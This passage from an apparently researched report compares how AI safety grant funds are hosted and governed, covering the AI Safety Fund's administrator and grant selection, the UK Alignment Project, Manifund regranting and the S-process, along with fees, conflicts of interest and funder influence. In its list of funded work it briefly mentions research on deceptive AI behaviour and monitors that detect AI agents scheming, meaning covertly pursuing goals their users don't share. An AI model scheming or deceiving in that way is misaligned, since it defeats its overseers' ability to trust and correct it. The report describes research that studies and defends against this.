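This does not suggest mismanagement. Funders of a research fund want their money spent on research, and the restrictions stopped Meridian Prime from using it for anything else. Restricted money can also pay for a fund's own administration where donor agreements allow it, so Meridian Prime did not have to run the AISF on $121,114. But while it held $11 million for its funders, it had almost no money of its own to cover the loss of another client, a lawsuit or a late payment.

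Meridian Prime therefore depended heavily on the finances of the wider Meridian group, which closed the following summer. Looking only at Meridian Prime's $13.2 million in total assets would have misled a funder about its financial strength. A better test is how many months an administrator and the organisation that employs its staff could operate on unrestricted money alone.

### What administration costs

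Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the money they receive for a project. Colvin explains that this isn't strictly a fee, because the money already belongs to the sponsor. In practice, the two sides negotiate the rate and write it into their agreement.

Northeastern University School of Law gives a typical range of 5% to 15% for fiscal sponsors' fees, and Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* puts the most common rates at 5% to 10%. OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers* gives averages, last checked in August 2026, of 12% for Model A and 7% for Model C. Model A fees are probably higher because the sponsor takes on much more, including insurance, board oversight and responsibility for employment claims, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

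On a $10 million fund, a 7% charge is $700,000, or about one and a half grants of the average size in the AISF's second round. A 12% charge is $1.2 million, or about two and a half grants. Recipients also have their own overheads. If the host keeps 7% and each university adds 10% to its direct research costs (the Foresight Institute's limit), about $8.45 million of the $10 million is left for research.

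The published averages may be a poor guide to what a fund like the AISF pays. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Social Impact Commons and National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, 2023) counted 12,184 sponsored projects with a total of $2.6 billion, or about $214,000 each. A fund more than 50 times that size, such as the AISF, can probably negotiate a lower rate. But the AISF's administrator also had to run calls for proposals and organise expert reviews, which ordinary sponsorship doesn't include. Meridian Prime's expenses were about 15% of its contributions in the year to September 2024, but that isn't a fee rate, because the expenses may include work for other clients and the AISF had not yet made most of its grants.

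A percentage charge is a drawback for a fund that wants to support critical research, because the administrator earns the same amount from a simple grant as from one that needs three outside reviewers and a lawyer. If it takes its $700,000 when the money arrives and the fund runs for three years, it has about $233,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two staff. That leaves little for the technical expertise that would make it less dependent on the companies, and even less for a reserve. Funders who want either will probably have to pay for it separately.

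### The hosts of other AI funds

Humanity AI relies on Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a host that does not specialize in AI, and other pooled AI funds have similar arrangements. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which began in 2017, used the Miami Foundation, a community foundation that holds charitable money for many local donors. The European AI & Society Fund is part of the Network of European Foundations, an association in Brussels.

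The European fund's legal position differs most from the AISF's. Its relations with donors depend on Belgian law and their agreements, and the IRS's doctrine of control and discretion matters only to donors who pay US tax. To contribute, an American private foundation generally has to either establish that the host is equivalent to a US public charity or exercise expenditure responsibility.

Humanity AI's legal structure is closer to the AISF's, but its founding funders are all foundations. None of them sells the AI models that its grantees might criticise, so it has less need for a host that can resist pressure from its funders. The funders also make their own grants, so part of the programme could continue if the host ran into difficulty.

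Meridian Prime, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Miami Foundation are all public charities, so a US foundation would get the same tax treatment from any of them. It is more useful to compare how many other funds each one hosts. A host with many funds can survive losing one because it still collects fees from the rest, but the funds compete for its attention. Meridian Prime apparently held one large fund and little else.

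## How grants are chosen and who has the last word

Meridian Prime had the legal right to choose the AISF's grants, but a charity can share that work with many other people. The work includes picking the topics, deciding who may apply, rejecting ineligible proposals, scoring the rest, approving the winners and signing the contracts. Whoever wrote the call for proposals a year earlier may have more influence over a grant than the person who approves it.

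Meridian Prime and the FMF published the AISF's topics, criteria and winners. They disclosed much less about who made each decision.

| Decision | Round one (2024) | Round two (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The FMF announced the main focus in 2023. Who narrowed it down is not public. | Meridian Prime issued the lists of topics. Who drafted or approved them is not public. |
| Invitation or open call | Invitation. Who suggested the names is not public. | Three open calls from Meridian Prime |
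| Screening | Projects had to study deployed models. Who checked is not public. | Meridian Prime published the rules. Who applied them is not public. |
| Expert scoring | Not public | Unnamed evaluators, using eight published criteria |
| Final approval | Apparently Meridian Prime. Whether anyone else had a vote is not public. | The FMF, by its own account. Whether it changed the evaluators' choices is not public. |
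| Contract | Apparently Meridian Prime | Meridian Prime wrote the template. Who signed is not public. |
| Veto by a funder | Not public | Not public |

### Setting the agenda

The Frontier Model Forum chose the broad subject before the administrator had made any grants. It announced in October 2023 that the fund would mainly support new ways to evaluate AI models and to "red team" them, meaning to probe them in a structured way for harmful capabilities and outputs. Companies need such tests for their own products, but regulators and the public can use them too, so the choice was not obviously self-serving. This focus left out a lot of AI safety research, including most theoretical work on why models misbehave.

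In April 2024 the administrator named three priorities for future open calls: identifying safety-critical risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting mitigations in place. The Frontier Model Forum published this update with a link to a form where researchers could comment on the agenda. The priorities had become three calls by the end of the year, but it is not known whether the researchers' comments changed anything.

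| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Proposals due | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Largest budget | $600,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Longest project | One year | One year | One year |
| Systems covered | Frontier models, their applications, and related tools such as biological design software | Frontier models and their deployed versions | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
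| Examples of topics | Whether models can help hide the making of a weapon; how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Whether models can find and exploit new vulnerabilities; phishing | How to verify an agent's identity; how well watermarks on AI-generated media resist removal |

Some of the topics came with detailed instructions on method. For cybersecurity, Meridian Prime asked for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI. It also asked for participants with relevant backgrounds and comparison groups with other kinds of help, such as internet access or an expert coach. This was sensible, because people who do better with a model than with no help might do just as well with a search engine. But it also meant that the call partly set the design of the winning studies in advance. Morgan State University later won a grant to compare people's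 cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

The companies may have helped those authors. In its launch notice, which the listings site Granted AI reproduces, Meridian promised to work with the FMF to draw on its members' technical expertise. At least three of the 15 works that Meridian Prime recommended to biosecurity and agent applicants came from the AISF's funders. This is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who knew the subject would probably have recommended some of the same papers.

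None of the three calls listed a topic about how AI companies behave, such as whether they keep their published safety commitments. Meridian Prime welcomed other ideas within each subject, but it asked for technical research on AI systems, and a study of a company's promises would have been hard to present as technical research. The agenda may therefore have protected the companies from some criticism without anyone having to reject a critical proposal.

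### Invited groups and open competition

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) expected a call for proposals within a few months of the launch, but the first open calls came almost 13 months after it. In the meantime, the AISF committed $4 million by invitation. According to the FMF, the 12 invited projects covered biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI.

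The AISF made grants much faster by invitation than through open calls. It announced its first round, which was by invitation, about six months after its launch, and by June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had reported that SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had completed their virus and bacteria tests. No applicant from the open calls had received a grant by then.

The drawback is that whoever writes the invitation list has most of the power, and a critic who is never invited has no rejection to contest. Outsiders don't know how many groups Meridian approached, whether any declined, or who suggested them, so they can't calculate the round's success rate or tell whether the companies had a say in the list.

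An open call lets strangers compete, but applying takes time. If each of the roughly 100 proposals in the second round took one person two weeks to write, applicants would have spent about four years of work in total, for 11 projects that could each last at most a year.

Open calls can also favour applicants who know the funder well enough to ask what it really wants. Meridian Prime dealt with this by answering questions publicly. Biosecurity and cybersecurity applicants had one week to submit questions, and the answers were due six weeks before the deadline.

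### What counted as a frontier model

Most of the screening rules left little room for judgment. A budget is either under $600,000 or it isn't.

The word "frontier" was harder to apply. In the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls, Meridian Prime linked to the FMF's definition instead of writing its own. The FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, as measured by either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

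Under this definition, a model remains a frontier model for a year after a better one comes into wide use. Suppose company A released the world's best model in January 2024 and company B overtook it that June. A's model would still have been a frontier model in January 2025, when proposals were due, but would have lost that status in June 2025, five months before the awards. A sensible funder would let the group switch to a newer model, but the new model might need different tests.

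The definition came from the FMF, an industry body, but it set the scope of the AISF, which Meridian Prime was supposed to run independently. It does not favour the FMF's members, since it covers any company's model that is capable enough. But if the FMF had narrowed the definition, the AISF's scope would presumably have narrowed too.

The restriction to deployed models goes back to the first round. It is practical because outside researchers usually can't get access to a model before its release, but it also lets each company decide when its model becomes eligible for AISF-funded study. The biosecurity call was less strict and allowed work on related tools. One winning project, from the California Institute of Technology, is about using AI to detect biological threats, which sounds more like building a tool than testing a frontier model.

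### The evaluators and the advisory committee

Meridian Prime explained its eight scoring criteria in some detail. Evaluators were to judge technical qualifications by degrees, publications and past projects, but an applicant without a track record could still win with a promising and well-defined project, especially with named expert advisers. A plan for getting feedback from other researchers was a separate criterion. Meridian Prime gave no weights or pass marks, so it is unclear whether, for example, an excellent score for impact could make up for a poor one for feasibility.

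It also did not name the evaluators. Meridian Prime left the title of another document in the page footers of the two November calls. That document is a May 2024 draft headed "AISF Terms of Reference" for what seems to be technical review or technical reviewers (the end of the title is cut off). Meridian Prime was apparently writing rules for expert reviewers six months before it opened the calls, which suggests an organised process, but the title does not show who could serve.

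The advisory committee is the most likely route for company influence. The FMF's 2023 plan put "experts from AI companies" on the committee alongside independent experts and grantmakers, but the FMF did not say how many, or whether they would be from the four companies that were paying.

The committee's powers are just as unclear. The announcement said only that the committee would support Meridian's work. In April 2024 the administrator mentioned one specific task, giving guidance on further ways to share AISF-funded research. That task carries much less power than a vote on grants, but a committee that advises on the work in general could also have commented on topics, suggested groups to invite or scored proposals.

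Company experts would be useful as scorers because one of the criteria was whether others could put the results into practice, and for many safety tests the AI companies would have to do that. An engineer at Google can say whether Google would use a test, but may also have reasons to dislike a test that Google's model is likely to fail.

Scorers can stop a proposal without a veto. Suppose nine people score a proposal on a ten-point scale, and three of them work for AI companies. If those three give it 2 and the other six give it 8, its average is (6 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 9 = 6, instead of 8 without the company experts. When only about one proposal in nine can win, that drop would probably keep it from being funded. Scores of 5 from the company experts would be unlikely to arouse suspicion, but they would still lower the average to 7.

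An administrator can guard against this fairly easily by ranking proposals by their median score instead of the average, so that the proposal in the example still scores 8. It can also exclude a company expert's score when the proposal concerns that company's models. Neither Meridian Prime nor the FMF has disclosed whether the AISF took measures like these.

### From scores to grants

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made the final decisions in the second round. It says it awarded the grants in November 2025, and it dates the announcement to 11 December. The announcement came 325 days after the biosecurity and cybersecurity deadline and 314 days after the deadline for agents. The winners probably heard earlier, because the awards came before the announcement, but even an award on 1 November would have come nine months after the later deadline.

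Meridian's closure explains only part of this. The last proposals were due at least four months before Meridian announced in June that it would close, enough time for many funders to score 100 proposals. During the handover, the AI Safety Fund posted a notice, preserved in a copy of its website, telling applicants that the FMF would announce the results.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes the selection only as "a rigorous review process", which leaves unclear how it used the work of Meridian's evaluators. The FMF may have approved their final list, kept their scores but chosen among the top proposals itself, or started again.

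If the FMF simply approved a finished list, the companies had little influence over the choice, whatever their formal power. If it made its own selection, an organisation whose board consists entirely of company staff decided which outside research into the companies' models to fund. The FMF could settle the question by saying who scored the proposals, when, and how many of their choices it changed.

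The winners were four universities and seven other organisations, including the AI safety groups Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Apollo is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, which roughly means covertly pursuing goals their users don't share. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. The FMF lists synthetic content as one of the round's subjects, but the term appears in none of the 11 project titles.

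The round's success rate, at most 11%, may be an overestimate, because the FMF calls the 100-odd entries "competitive proposals" and may have left out those that failed the screening. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes much smaller grants, approved 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) in the 11 months to March 2024, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Excluding the 153 that it rejected at first sight, the rate was 23.7%. If the AISF also screened out 18.5% of its applications and did not count them, its true success rate was about 9%.

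The average grant was close to the limit for agents and about four-fifths of the limit for the other two subjects. Funding all 100 proposals at that average would have cost about $47 million, nearly four times the size of the fund, so most applicants had to be turned down.

Money was not the only limit, though. The two rounds left up to $2.8 million of the fund's $12 million before running costs, enough for perhaps five more grants of average size. Meridian Prime had hoped to fund eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone, and more if the proposals were good enough. Judging by their titles, six to eight of the 11 winners fall under those two subjects. The FMF may have found the next proposals too weak or preferred to keep the money, which it plans to spend on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. Either way, whoever decides how much to spend in a round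 also decides whether the proposals just below the cutoff are funded.

### A second chance with other funders

If the AISF rejected a strong proposal, Meridian Prime could show it to other philanthropists with the applicant's agreement.

This kind of brokering could help critical research. If a company expert's low score kept a good proposal out of the AISF, a philanthropist with no connection to the company could still pay for it. The second funder would also spend less on finding and judging the project. But Meridian Prime chose which applications to recommend, so a proposal its evaluators marked down unfairly might never reach another funder. Applicants also had to accept that more people would see their unpublished ideas.

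There are no published figures on how many applicants agreed, how many proposals Meridian Prime forwarded, or how many of those were funded. The ten-month wait may have reduced the benefit, because some applicants would have given up or found other funding in the meantime.

### Signing the contract

Asking applicants to accept Meridian Prime's template agreement in advance avoided a common delay, in which a university's lawyers object to the terms after the funder has chosen the project. It also let researchers see the terms before spending weeks on a proposal.

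By the time of the awards, however, Meridian was closing and the FMF was managing the fund. The FMF has not said whether it used the same template or signed the agreements itself. A university that checked a charity's terms in January 2025 may have been dealing with a business league in November.

### How the Alignment Project decides

The UK AI Security Institute has disclosed more about how it chose grants for the Alignment Project. It also asked most applicants for less work. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on results and timing, and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal.

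According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the decisions were to pass through several hands:

1. Staff checked that applicants were eligible.
2. Research Sponsors, experts whom the institute assigns to projects, judged the expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability to deliver.
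3. Each shortlisted applicant spent about three weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor.
4. A separate panel, which excluded the Research Sponsors, reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations.
5. A Selection Board Panel made the funding decisions.

The institute kept sponsors off the later panel because someone who has spent three weeks improving a proposal is likely to advocate for it. The Selection Board Panel, at least formally, made the final decision.

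The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them (at most 13%) and funded 60 of those (59%). About 94% of rejections came at the first stage, so the Research Sponsors who read the short applications had more influence over what the project did not fund than the panel that made the final decision.

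The sponsors may also have had to work very quickly. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline for expressions of interest and the results. Unless the sponsors started reading before the deadline, they would have had to read more than 100 applications a day. The AISF's evaluators had far fewer proposals to review and ended up with much more time to do it.

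The two-stage design spared applicants a lot of effort. The Alignment Project made 60 grants from 101 full proposals, or fewer than two proposals per grant, while the AISF needed at least nine per grant. Final results also came sooner, about five months after the first deadline. The institute announced the winners in February 2026, together with OpenAI's contribution, though it had originally planned to tell applicants in November.

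The funders had a more open role in the Alignment Project than in the AISF. The institute told applicants that each funder in the coalition could review and score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection, but the coalition also includes Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and it is not known whether any of them scored proposals themselves. The funding agreement is between the host organisation and "the funder(s)", so a company could be a party to it. In these respects the project is not fully a pooled fund, because its money does not all come under one set of rules.

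Letting each funder withhold only its own money may be better for critics than giving every funder a veto, because a company that dislikes a study can't stop a foundation from paying for it. In the earlier example, eight funders each had a 0.1 probability of independently objecting to a critical proposal, which gave it a 43% chance of surviving if each had a veto. Without vetoes, the proposal would fail only if all eight objected, a chance of one in 100 million. The real chance of failure would be higher, because funders often agree with each other and those willing to pay may have too little money left.

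Outsiders can also check the Alignment Project for possible conflicts of interest more easily than they can check the AISF. The UK government has publicly named several members of the project's expert advisory board, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of the project's first 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for work on a safer design for AI systems. The published procedure gives the board no vote on grants, and the institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage, so this is not evidence of favouritism. But outsiders can see the connection and ask about it, which they couldn't do if a member of the AISF's committee had a similar connection to one of its 23 grants.

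The payment terms also give the funders some power after the award. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the group has reported on its milestones. If a group can't finish its project, a formal review may result in the group losing its funding or being asked to return part of it.

Most rejected applicants got no individual feedback, but the institute told them they could revise their proposals and try again in a later round, which it planned to open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

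## Regranting through individuals with their own budgets

In regranting, each regrantor chooses grants alone from a separate budget, while an intermediary keeps legal control of the money. A critical proposal therefore needs only one supporter, whereas at the AISF or the Alignment Project it needs approval from several people in turn.

The main example in AI safety is Manifund, a US charity whose legal name is Manifold for Charity. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million. Two other funders have used looser versions of this model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm to combine individual recommenders' judgments, and the Long-Term Future Fund had several managers share one budget.

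### One grant, from budget to payment

Lyptus Research is a small group in Sydney that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 it had just published its first major study and had run out of money. Its founder, Sean Peters, used *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* to request $100,000 to keep the team together for two months, including $20,000 of back pay and a 5% fiscal sponsorship fee.

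The money came from the budget of Joel Becker, who worked at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Becker was among the first ten regrantors Manifund (2025) announced for that year's programme, each with at least $100,000 to give away. Donors supply these budgets and can pick which regrantor to back, but they cannot veto grants. Manifund thinks vetoes would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better.

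Regrantors cannot withdraw the money for themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had a "charity balance" of $69,225 and a cash balance of zero in his Manifund account. A regrantor's choice is formally a recommendation to Manifund, which fits the IRS's rule that a charity must control the money it passes on.

Becker recommended the full $100,000 and published his reasons. He thought the Lyptus study, which drew on ten professional security practitioners, was competent, but guessed that the newest models would solve all its tasks. He wanted much harder ones. He also complained that Peters kept asking for too little.

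Manifund then had to approve the grant. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* requires a grantee to sign an agreement to spend the money on charitable purposes, to stay out of election campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to lobby. Staff check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to its regrantors often. It is stricter when a regrantor advises or helps run the project, and it generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

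Austin Chen approved the Lyptus grant on Manifund's behalf, citing the enthusiasm of Becker and others at METR. Chen's public comment contained no separate technical assessment. Manifund had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over the grant, while the real authority was Becker's. Manifund explained when it launched the programme that approval sends the money to the grantee's account on its site, where the grantee can withdraw it.

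Peters took Becker's advice and proposed two larger budgets, for $300,000 and $600,000. Becker contributed $50,000, the last of his regranting budget, and started asking other funders to help. No other regrantor contributed. Including two earlier grants, Peters and his group had now received $223,000 on one person's judgment. Their study also adapted one of METR's methods, so Becker was very well placed to judge the work but had an obvious reason to favor it.

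### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Twelve recommenders used it to advise Jaan Tallinn on a round that totaled $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

For each project, a recommender states how much value each further dollar would add. A simple version needs only two numbers, the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money becomes useless. Tallinn rates the recommenders in the same way, giving higher values to those he trusts more. An algorithm then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it assigns money to the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, then passes that money to the project where the recommender thinks it would add the most value.

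Suppose Tallinn has $60,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ruth and Ivan, equally, so they take turns directing $10,000 at a time. The projects are a new cybersecurity test and a study of whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Ruth values the first dollar to the test at 10 and the first dollar to the study at 2. Ivan's values are 10 and 9. Each value falls by 1 for every $10,000 the project has received from either of them, except that Ivan's value for the test falls by 2, because he thinks a small version would be enough.

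| Turn | Recommender | Value of more money for the test | Value of more money for the study | $10,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 10 | 2 | Test |
| 2 | Ivan | 8 | 9 | Study |
| 3 | Ruth | 9 | 1 | Test |
| 4 | Ivan | 6 | 8 | Study |
| 5 | Ruth | 8 | 0 | Test |
| 6 | Ivan | 4 | 7 | Study |

Each project gets $30,000. Ivan would have paid for the start of the test, but Ruth had already done so before his turn came. Ruth thinks the study is barely worth funding but cannot stop it. A committee that backed only the project with the higher average score would have given all the money to the test, which averaged 10 to the study's 5.5.

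Averaging the two recommenders' full set of values would give the study more money, with $20,000 going to the study and $40,000 to the test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses this method for part of its money, through a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. In 2025, that part was $3.58 million of the total.

A few recommenders can secure a large grant. In one of the largest recommendations of 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, got $1,607,000. The three recommenders on the round's Freedom Track, which focuses on avoiding concentrations of authority, accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and the six on its Main Track accounted for $46,000. The Main Track's recommenders may also have favored the institute but given little because a recommender has little reason to fund what a colleague has already covered.

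Ruth cannot block the study, but Tallinn could by trusting only her, in which case the test would get all $60,000. In the real round he could also adjust the final amounts. The S-process protects a project from hostile recommenders but not from the funder. This would matter more if four AI companies were rating the recommenders than it does with one philanthropist.

### A shared pot and a conflict policy

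The Long-Term Future Fund was closer to a committee, with managers voting on grants from a single pot. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $42,000.

In practice, one manager usually investigated an application and the others provided only basic oversight. The managers were part-time and could spend at most about an hour of their combined time on each grant. The fund was therefore more like regranting than its voting rules suggest.

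The manager who understood a project best often knew the people behind it. An early draft of the fund's conflict-of-interest policy therefore relied mainly on disclosure. Its author expected a significant share of grants to go to people the managers had dealt with before, and did not want most of these relationships to disqualify a grant.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
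|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic relationship that is current or ended less than a year ago | The manager does not vote |
| Shared home, or a serious relationship that ended more than a year ago | The manager may vote, but the fund publishes the tie if it makes the grant |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together), or a joint project with at least $10,000 or 50 hours at stake | The manager discloses the tie and may vote |
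| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

Under a separate draft policy, managers could not propose grants to any organisation that had employed them in the past 12 months, and could vote on such grants only if they were arguing against them.

Some readers thought the draft was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators, and pointed out that they could still tell the other managers what they knew. The author replied that, in practice, managers who recuse themselves stop arguing for a grant, and often nobody else on the team has the expertise to argue for it. Good projects would then lose funding because their founders had got to know a grantmaker.

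That reply is fairly convincing for a part-time team with one specialist per subject, but the problem is mostly one of staffing. With two specialists in each subject, one could stand aside without much loss of expertise. EA Funds has given the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, full-time staff. At its launch, though, the staff were a head of fund and an associate still to be hired, so if the head stood aside, the fund would lose much of its expertise.

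Another reader compared the fund to a listed company. A grantmaker that advises one or two rich donors can explain a conflict to them privately, but a fund that takes money from the public has to publish it. The draft provided for some of this disclosure. The fund would publish a manager's tie to a housemate, but generally not a decision to stand aside or the reason for it, so, oddly, outsiders would learn least about the closest relationships. This protected people's privacy, and a manager with such a close tie had no vote, but donors still had to trust that the remaining managers had not done a colleague a favour.

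### Speed, size and openness

Manifund is the fastest of the three. It can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round. For 2026, it set a deadline of 22 April for its main round, planned to announce the results in September, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds. It offsets some of the delay with "Speculation Grants", advances that trusted individuals approve while the round is running. Most organisations receive these within a month of approval.

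These times have different starting points. Manifund's week begins after a regrantor has decided to make a grant, and by then the applicant may have spent months looking for an interested regrantor.

| | Manifund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to June 2026 | 2025 round | 2017 to 2026 |
| Grants | 146 | 88 recommendations | More than 820 |
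| Total | $2.0 million | $34.33 million | Just under $35 million |
| Average | About $14,000 | About $390,000 | About $42,000 |
| Median | About $6,500 | About $240,000 | Not available |

Half of Manifund's grants in this period were for roughly $5,000 or less, and many paid for expenses such as a trip to a conference. The ten largest made up over two-fifths of the money. The average grant in the AISF's second round was about $475,000, more than a single regrantor with a $100,000 budget could have paid. The S-process can fund projects of that size, but unlike Manifund, it cannot pay an individual researcher who has no fiscal sponsor. The Transformative AI Fund is aiming for the range in between, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund has promised quick replies but has not yet set a target time.

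Manifund is also the most open. It publishes the regrantor, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's explanation, and sends people who need privacy to other funders. Some explanations are missing from its summary of the programme, including one for a $30,000 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts, broken down by track, and named nine of its twelve recommenders in 2025. One of the anonymous recommenders was on the Freedom Track, so outsiders cannot check that person's ties to the recipients. The track's three members accounted for $13.99 million, several times the $2 million to $4 million the fund had estimated. EA Funds plans to list the Transformative AI Fund's grants in a public database and to include any confidential ones only in its overall totals.

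### Criticisms and replies

Regranting can lead to favouritism, and Manifund makes little effort to stop regrantors from funding people they know. It has said it would rather see Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher and regrantor, fund the people he mentors than the organisation that runs the mentoring programme. It reasons that a mentor has private information and that the mentees are less visible to large funders.

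*Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) uses Timaeus, an interpretability research group, as its main example. In 2023 four regrantors gave its founders $143,200, their first research funding. One of the regrantors, Hubinger, had mentored one of the founders. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the charity Manifund treats its early grants like shares in a start-up and values them at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost.

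This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figure measures how much another funder later paid, not how much safer anyone is, and because Manifund picked the example while raising money. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its other early funding anyway. If so, the regrantors mainly let the group start several months sooner. That is still a good return on $143,200 if the research is valuable, and it shows that a close tie can lead to a well-chosen grant, but it is little evidence of how often close ties lead to bad ones.

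Regrantors can reduce conflicts of interest without recusing themselves. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of the research training programme MATS, wanted to fund a project to assess the impact of AI safety organisations. He disclosed his roles in the field and paid for only part of the project, so that donors with fewer ties would also have to judge it worth funding. Becker's grants to Lyptus had no such check, since nobody else contributed.

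Another criticism is that regrantors do not always look for the obscure projects that justify the programme. A quarter of the money in the 2025 cycle went to two established organisations, Forethought ($365,000 from five regrantors) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000 from four). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for both in the same year, including $1.3 million for Lightcone. One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, admitted that Lightcone was not what he had meant to fund. Others replied that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources. That may be true, but Lightcone was established enough for donors to find without a regrantor.

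Many donors also ask why they should trust part-timers when professional grantmakers exist. Manifund answers that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. This argument is plausible for small budgets but gets weaker as they grow. Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026, enough to start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

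Part-time regrantors also cost little. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5%, less than most fiscal sponsors charge, partly because the regrantors find and evaluate the grants. Manifund handles the legal and financial work, and its early record there was uneven. In Manifund's *Legal notes*, an undated internal document, a staff member considered whether the charity could handle payments for the Long-Term Future Fund and worried that its accounting was "pretty loose", with all the money in "one big pot". The notes are from when Manifund was new and may no longer describe its practice. A donor making a restricted gift should still ask how Manifund keeps that money separate from its other funds.

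Where regrantors work also matters for research that might embarrass AI companies. Of the first ten regrantors for 2025, only Nanda worked for a company that pays into the AISF. Becker has since moved to Anthropic, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026). Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and it now wants such people to put in some of their own money. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, it invites anyone with at least $50,000 to give away to become a regrantor, and offers to handle the agreements and payments. When regrantors fund their own grants, Manifund is little more than a fiscal sponsor.

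A regrantor who declines to fund a study cannot stop another from funding it, but this protects critics of AI companies less if most regrantors work for those companies. Donors can help address this through Manifund by adding to a particular regrantor's budget or nominating a new regrantor with no ties to the companies.

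## Rules that keep funders away from grantees

A donor can choose a regrantor with no ties to AI companies, but the researcher who receives the grant may still depend on a company for access to its model, for the next grant or for a job. Funders can influence research in at least six ways, and each needs its own rule.

| Route | Rule that closes it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Funders have no vote | Funders may still set the topics or advise the people who vote |
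| Contract terms | The administrator writes the contract, pays in advance and leaves the results with the researchers | The administrator may choose terms that it expects the funders to like |
| Review before publication | Funders may comment by a fixed date but cannot block a paper | Researchers may soften a paper to avoid a quarrel, and a security review can still stop it |
| Access to models | The company promises access to every approved grantee, whatever the results | The company picks the version, the dates and the safeguards |
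| Renewal | People with no stake in the results judge the next application | Funders can decline to refill the whole fund |
| Later jobs and grants | Waiting periods and public disclosure | Researchers may still hope for a job or grant after the waiting period |

A ban on funder votes is easy to write and keeps vetoes from adding up, which would hurt critical proposals most. Funders' other routes of influence need more detailed rules, because a funder that had no part in choosing a project can still change or delay it.

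### Contracts, payments and ownership

A funder can have a lot of control over a study without any right to review the paper. Under the *Standard Grant Agreement* of ARIA, a British government research agency, grantees may not change their project without ARIA's written agreement or unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests, including changes to the size of the grant. These clauses are fairly harmless when ARIA uses them, because it has no AI model to sell.

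Powers to limit what a grantee studies or to propose a smaller grant would be much more worrying in a contract with an AI company. Suppose a group is testing whether a company's model helps with phishing, and notices in the third month that the model also leaks users' data. The company could refuse to let the group investigate the leak, or propose a smaller grant, without asking to see a draft. Giving these powers to the administrator alone removes most of the danger.

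The timing of payments also affects how much a grantee has to lose. A group that receives $480,000 in four quarterly instalments and finds something embarrassing in the fifth month still has $240,000 to lose, while a group paid in full at the start has nothing to lose from this grant. A withheld payment would hurt most on larger projects, for which the Foresight Institute may use instalments. An administrator that wants some protection against failed projects can tie payments to work done, such as recruiting 100 participants, and never to what the work finds.

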